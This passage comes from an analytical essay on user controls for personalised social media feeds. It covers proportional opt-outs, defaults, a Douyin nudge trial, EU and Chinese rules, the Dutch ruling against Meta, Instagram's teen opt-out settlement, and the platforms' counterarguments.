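The kind of control probably also matters. *How Technology Encourages Political Selective Exposure*, an article on the theory behind this research, distinguishes customisation by topic from customisation by ideology. Asking for more news about taxes needn't exclude either political side, whereas asking for conservative news excludes one. Liu and colleagues' sliders allowed both kinds of customisation. Multiple profiles could too, if a person created one for economics and another for the opinions of people they already agree with.

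A proportional opt-out gives users less scope to narrow their feeds. If the feed starts out fully personalised, they can only add non-personalised items, which will usually make it more varied. But if only half of the feed is personalised at first, a slider would let users raise that share to 100% and lose the variety the platform used to give them.

The overall effect also depends on who the users are. Liu and colleagues cite Munson and Resnick's distinction between "challenge-averse" readers, who are happiest with news they agree with, and "diversity-seeking" readers, who like some disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' own study, news became less extreme on average, but by design only a third of the sample started in the group with the mildest news. If that group had been four-fifths of the sample and everyone had reacted in the same way, average extremeness would have risen slightly, by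 about 0.04 points. The same sliders could therefore make news milder on one platform and more extreme on another.

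## Defaults, legal opt-outs and what platforms offer

In most of these experiments, researchers chose people's feeds for them or showed them the controls. On an ordinary platform, people have to find a control, use it and sometimes use it again the next day. How much the control changes their feeds therefore depends on the default (what people get if they do nothing), how many steps it takes to change the default, and persistence (how long the change lasts).

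### One user's path to a chronological feed

Adults in the United States can limit Instagram to posts from accounts they follow by using its chronological Following feed, which Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) lists among its tools. The user opens a menu on the home screen and taps "Following", and the recommended posts disappear. However, Loynds (2026), in *9 Changes Meta Has To Make To Facebook And Instagram*, notes that Instagram goes back to the personalised feed when the user relaunches the app.

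The user could instead snooze recommendations. According to ConnectSafely's *Parent's Guide to Instagram*, tapping the X in the corner of a suggested post gives the option to snooze all suggested posts for 30 days. This removes posts from strangers, but the other posts are still ranked, and the suggestions return afterwards.

For someone who relaunches the app ten times a day, the difference in effort is enormous:

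| Control | Taps each time | How long it lasts | Taps per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following feed that resets | 2 | One visit | 7,300 |
| Snooze | 2 | 30 days | About 24 |
| A choice that persists | 2 | Until the user changes it | 2 |

Hardly anyone will make 7,300 taps a year. If a user who wants no personalised content remembers to switch feeds on six visits out of ten, and all visits are equally long, 40% of what they see still comes from the personalised feed.

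Extra steps also reduce the number of people who reach a control. If a fifth of the remaining people give up at each step, 80% get through one step, 51% get through three and 33% get through five.

### How many people switch

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Instagram has tested the Following feed as a default several times. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said in 2024 that some people liked it while "a bunch of people" forgot they were in it. Ammon News' *US teens, and only teens, can have a 'Following' feed*, a reprint of an Engadget article, quotes him.

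This makes take-up figures hard to interpret. Suppose 20% of users firmly prefer a chronological feed, 30% firmly prefer a personalised one, and the other 50% keep the default. Then 20% of users end up with the chronological feed if the personalised feed is the default, and 70% do if the chronological feed is. A company could cite the 20% as proof that few people want a chronological feed, and a critic could cite the 70% as proof that most people do, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases.

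Few figures are published on how many users choose an unprofiled feed, and neither Meta nor Douyin appears to publish its own. The best estimate for a large platform is probably from Gauthier and colleagues, who found that 24% of their participants were already using X's chronological feed, but the figure dates from 2023 and covers only people who agreed to take part in a study of politics. Some people also opt out and then change their minds, including three Xiaohongshu users whom Li and colleagues interviewed.

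### A trial of messages on Douyin

Some people might keep the default because nobody has given them a reason to change it. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, registered a trial to test this on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where users can turn personalisation off with one click.

The plan was to assign 1,200 users at random to three groups of 400. The first group would read that turning personalisation off can help prevent overuse and, a week later, that it can broaden their sources of information. The second group would get the same messages in the opposite order. The third would get unrelated messages of similar length.

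The researchers planned to track whether people turned personalisation off and how long they spent on Douyin. They would also ask about well-being, working efficiency, political polarisation and attitudes to the platform. A final survey would follow four weeks after the main one. Some people might turn personalisation off and then back on, so the surveys also included questions about why. One possible reason is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, such as an entertaining feed tonight, even when someone wants to use Douyin less.

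Both treatment groups eventually receive both messages, so the first week gives the cleanest comparison between the two messages. After that, any difference between the groups reflects the order in which they received the messages.

All participants, including those in the control group, would upload screenshots of the opt-out page. This is more reliable than asking people to remember their settings, but it means everyone has to find the switch. The trial therefore tests whether giving people a reason to use the switch persuades those who already know where it is. Outside the trial, many users don't know, so the same message might have less effect unless it came with a link.

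With 400 people per group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points if around half of participants turn personalisation off. If only 5% of the control group turn it off, the trial could detect an increase to about 10%.

The message about broader information may also overstate the benefit. It is based on a 2021 study of Facebook, and in the experiments on X, leaving the algorithmic feed did not consistently give people more varied news.

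The registry entry dates from May 2025, before the first messages were due to go out, and lists no results or papers.

### The legal minimum in the EU and China

The EU's Digital Services Act has two articles on recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions which main parameters their recommender systems use, why some count for more than others, and what options users have to change them. If a platform offers several options for ordering content, users must be able to choose between them at any time, and the control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the content appears.

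Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each of their recommender systems, they must provide at least one option that is not based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests, behaviour or location.

A platform with separate systems for its home feed and its short videos therefore needs an option without profiling for each. But Article 38 doesn't require that option to be the default, specify what the feed should contain, or require the platform to stop recording what people watch.

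China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022. Article 17 requires providers to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches recommendations off, the provider must stop them immediately. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that the system uses for recommendations.

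The duty on tags goes further than anything in the two European articles, because it lets users correct their profile without giving it up. In the cooking example, with 32 points for cooking and 2 for each of four other topics, deleting the cooking tag would leave a feed split evenly among the other four. But the deletion would last only if the system also stopped inferring the tag. Otherwise, if the user found a recipe through search and opened it, cooking would return with 5 of 13 points, enough for about four slots in ten.

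Tags are also an imperfect match for modern recommender systems, many of which work from a user's raw history or from embeddings, which are lists of numbers without individual labels. If a company lets users view and delete tags but keeps the history behind them, deleting a tag may change little.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Neither European article specifies how long a platform must keep a user's choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this in 2025.

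A court in Amsterdam ruled in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram had to give Dutch users a direct way to choose an unprofiled timeline. According to Particle News' *Dutch Court Orders Meta To Offer Simple, Persistent Opt-Out From Profiled Feeds*, the court found that automatically switching people back to the personalised feed was a dark pattern, a design that steers or tricks users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The Digital Services Act prohibits such designs. Meta had to keep a user's choice when they closed the app or moved to another part of it.

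Meta had two weeks to comply or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. It said it would appeal. According to PYMNTS, Meta's main arguments were that it had already made major changes to comply with the Digital Services Act, that it had told Dutch users how to browse without personalisation, and that the matter belonged with the European Commission rather than national courts. Meta warned that such cases "threaten the digital single market".

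This last argument has some merit, because if courts in 27 countries each decide how a feed menu should work, a company could end up with 27 different menus. But little in the Dutch order was specific to the Netherlands, and Meta could have kept its menus the same by making the change everywhere.

By August 2026, Bits of Freedom had won twice in court against Meta. *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), by Bits of Freedom policy adviser Rejo Zenger, describes how the group then spent months using Meta's apps to check whether the company was carrying out the court's orders. The title, which means "From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", suggests that the group was satisfied with at least the main change.

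The fine was small for a company of Meta's size. Its 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to Newsday, or about €5 million every 15 minutes worldwide, though its Dutch revenue is much lower. The European Commission poses a larger threat because it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act, or up to about $12 billion for Meta.

The court's reasoning could also apply to finer controls. If a platform let users set a personalised share of 0.7 but reset it to 1 whenever they closed the app, it would be overriding their choice in much the same way. But the Dutch ruling concerned feeds not based on profiling rather than sliders, and it doesn't bind courts in other EU countries.

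### Instagram's opt-out for American teenagers

In the United States, the biggest change has come from a settlement. The attorneys general of most states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked and of misleading the public about the risks. The case went to trial in August 2026, and Meta settled in the second week of the trial. A federal judge approved the agreement with the 29 states in that trial on the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

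Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion under the settlement, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), though news reports often put the figure at $18 billion. Meta pays the difference between the minimum and maximum only if competitors such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree to similar terms. The payments run over ten years (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026), so even the maximum averages less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

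Most of the new protections limit when and for how long teenagers can use the apps, but one requires Meta to offer users under 18 a feed that isn't personalised. Meta began introducing this feed in December 2026.

*Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a new option lets teenagers remove recommended posts from the home feed, the Reels video feed or both. They then see only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. They can still return to the personalised For You feed.

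The option is for 13- to 17-year-olds with Instagram Teen Accounts in most US states. Meta may also include users it believes are teenagers, even if they gave an adult date of birth. Adults can't make the Following feed their default, although many have asked to for years.

Accounts differ on who can set a teenager's default feed. Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General* says that Meta must let teenagers select the non-personalised feed as their default, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the option as open to both teenagers and their supervising parents. But the Engadget article that Ammon News reprinted carries a correction stating that only a supervising parent or guardian can change the default. *Meta propose un fil sans recommandations aux ados américains* (Loupia, 2026) also says that parents choose which feed opens first, on both Instagram and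 Facebook.

Meta may still have time to extend the choice to teenagers themselves. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the company has four to six months to introduce the account protections. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the first payment was due by 26 September, within 30 days of the settlement taking effect. The six months therefore began in late August and end in late February 2027.

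Until then, a teenager without a supervising parent may be no better off than the adult who has to choose the Following feed on every visit. Teenagers with a supervising parent get a default that lasts, though the parent may have chosen it. That default can still help those who want to spend less time on recommended videos, and they can open the For You feed whenever they like.

The settlement does more than the European rules to make people aware of the option, because Meta has to show teenagers prompts with clear options to turn off personalised feeds and autoplay. According to IAPP, the first prompt must appear within ten days of a teenager creating an account, and others must follow. The prompts save teenagers from having to search for the setting, though they don't change the default.

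In *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial*, the children's rights group 5Rights objects that the chronological feed remains optional rather than the default, and that the settlement doesn't really shift responsibility for children's safety back to Meta. This criticism is serious if many teenagers would keep whatever feed they were given. The case for leaving the feed optional is that its quality depends on the accounts a user follows, and the three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram found more content from untrustworthy sources in chronological feeds, at least among adults.

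### What the rules mean for finer controls

None of these rules requires a proportional opt-out or multiple profiles.

| Rule | Full opt-out | Proportional opt-out | Multiple profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | Doesn't require it | Permits it, but may require easy access | Permits them, but may require easy access |
| EU, Article 38 | Requires it from the largest platforms | Permits it if users can also avoid profiling completely | Permits them if users can also avoid profiling completely |
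| China, Article 17 | Requires it | Permits it if users can also switch personalisation off | Ignores them, but lets users choose or delete tags |
| Meta settlement | Requires it for US teenagers | Ignores it | Ignores them |

A slider could satisfy Article 38 by itself if it went down to zero and the system stopped using the profile at that setting. A minimum setting of 10% would not be enough. Adding an empty profile would also fall short, because the system would start profiling the user again after the first few clicks.

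Article 27 would probably affect the design of both controls. A platform that offered three saved profiles for ordering a feed would arguably be offering "several options", so it would have to put the menu close to the feed. It is less clear whether every position on a slider counts as an option.

The rules may discourage platforms from offering a slider. A company that has built a full opt-out has already done what the law requires, and with any further control it would have more to explain in its terms and conditions and regulators would have more to question.

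### Controls for topics

Platforms have been adding controls of a different kind. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), a reprint from TechCrunch, describes recent tools on three apps:

| Tool | What users can do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | See the topics that shape their recommendations and ask for more or less of each | No set end date |
| Threads' Your Algo | Ask for more or less of a topic | One, three or seven days |
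| TikTok's Manage Topics | Move a slider for each broad topic and filter out keywords | No set end date |

Instagram introduced Your Algorithm for Reels in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026. Threads, which Meta also owns, launched Dear Algo in February 2026, which let users request changes to their feeds by writing a public post. Since June, they have also been able to do this privately. TikTok launched its topic sliders in 2024 and later added filters that recognise synonyms, so blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation".

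These tools give users something that many of the people interviewed by Li and colleagues lacked, a direct way to ask for a topic. They can also make a feed more varied. Suppose the cooking enthusiast moves a topic slider that halves the 32 points for cooking. The other four topics still have 2 points each, so cooking falls from 80% of the feed to 67%, and the Gini-Simpson index rises from 0.35 to 0.53. (Halving is an assumption for the example, not TikTok's actual rule.)

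But every item in that feed still depends on the user profile, so the personalised share remains 1. The user gets fewer cooking videos and more videos on other topics that the system expects them to like. Someone who wants three posts in ten to be chosen without predictions of their tastes can't ask for that with a list of topics. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) points out in its headline that users also can't ask Your Algorithm for more posts from accounts they follow.

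The temporary requests on Threads come closer to multiple profiles, since they let people ask for different things at different times. They also avoid some preference debt, because a forgotten request expires within a week. But people can't go back to an expired request as they could to a saved profile, so someone who wants a feed about work on weekdays and football at weekends has to keep making the same requests.

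A temporary request may also have lasting effects. Suppose the cooking enthusiast asks for more football for three days and opens five football posts. If the system counts these clicks in the usual way, football rises from 2 of 40 points to 27 of 65, and it still gets about four slots in ten after the request expires. The user may welcome this if they have come to love football, but not if they only wanted to follow one tournament. Recording the clicks in a separate history would prevent them from affecting the usual feed.

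No large social media platform appears to let users set the personalised share of their feed or store several profiles in one account. Users can approximate the first by alternating between feeds. For example, reading seven posts in the For You feed for every three in the Following feed gives a personalised share of 0.7, although users have to keep count themselves. They can approximate the second by opening a separate account for each profile.

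However, Meta may be able to link such accounts. Loynds reports that Meta says it will be able to detect teenagers who use several accounts to get round the new time limit, though this doesn't mean that it mixes the accounts' recommendations.

### The platforms' case

The platforms' most common argument is that people are happier with personalised feeds. Mosseri said that whenever Instagram tested a default Following feed, people used the app less and less over time and reported being less satisfied with it. The fall in satisfaction is harder to dismiss than the fall in use, which critics could explain as people escaping a bad habit.

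Instagram has not published the figures behind these remarks, so outsiders can't tell how large the effects were. The independent evidence is mixed. People assigned to chronological feeds in the experiment with Meta spent much less time on the platforms, as Mosseri would predict. In the three-week study on X, however, satisfaction was almost identical with the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

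The tests also measured averages among people who hadn't necessarily asked for the change, and Mosseri acknowledged that some of them were happy with it. Letting those people keep the Following feed as their default would help them without changing anyone else's feed. So the tests are a good argument against making a chronological feed everyone's default, but a weak one against letting people choose it permanently.

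Mosseri answers that other people are affected too. When someone uses Instagram less, their friends receive fewer likes, comments and messages, and then use it less themselves, which he described as a rapid decline. This could be a real harm, particularly to people who rely on Instagram to keep in touch. But it would be strange to deny someone a quieter feed because their friends would miss their likes, and the effect should be much smaller if only a minority switches.

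Platforms can also object that more controls make an app more complicated, and some of Wu and colleagues' interviewees shared this worry. The objection is reasonable for multiple profiles, which need storage, names and a way to switch. It is less convincing for a single slider that sets the personalised share of the feed, since TikTok already has a separate slider for each of many topics.

Platforms also have a financial reason for caution, because advertisers pay for people's attention and less time on an app usually means less revenue. In the earlier example, 20% of users choose a chronological feed when they have to switch to it, and 70% end up with one when it is the default. If these users spend 20% less time on the app and revenue falls in proportion, the company loses 4% of its revenue in the first case and 14% in the second. For a company with Meta's revenue, that would be about $8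 billion or $28 billion a year. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a company might accept an optional feed and resist a new default.

The loss may be smaller in practice because a chronological feed can still carry personalised advertisements. Opting out of profiling for the feed doesn't necessarily stop the company from using the same profile to sell ads.

A proportional opt-out could cost a company less than a full one. Suppose the 20% of users who would have chosen the chronological feed set the personalised share to 0.7 instead, and spend 6% less time on the platform rather than 20% less. The company then loses 1.2% of its revenue instead of 4%. Users who would have kept the fully personalised feed might also move the slider, which would add to the loss. But if they also chose 0.7, the slider would cost the company more than the full opt-out only if they made up more than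 about 47% of all users. This assumes that time spent falls linearly as the personalised share is reduced, which nobody has tested, and that nobody still switches to the chronological feed.

In the United States, platforms also object on free speech grounds. A 2024 California law restricts personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent. Meta (2025) argues in its complaint against the law that all its feeds reflect its own "expressive choices", a phrase from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. On this view, a feed is somewhat like a newspaper page, and the government may not tell the company how to arrange it.

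The comparison works better for rules a platform applies to everyone, such as giving less prominence to violent posts, than for the part of the ranking that predicts what each person will click on. The Supreme Court expressly left open how the Constitution applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A law that lets users choose between feeds interferes less with a company's speech than one that dictates what the feeds contain, though it still requires the company to build something it may not want to offer.

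A proportional opt-out can fit awkwardly into existing rules. California's law, for example, covers feeds that select or prioritise posts using information about the user "in whole or in part". It would therefore seem to cover a feed with a personalised share of 0.1 as well as one with a share of 1. Lowering the share would not help a platform avoid the restrictions unless the share reached zero.
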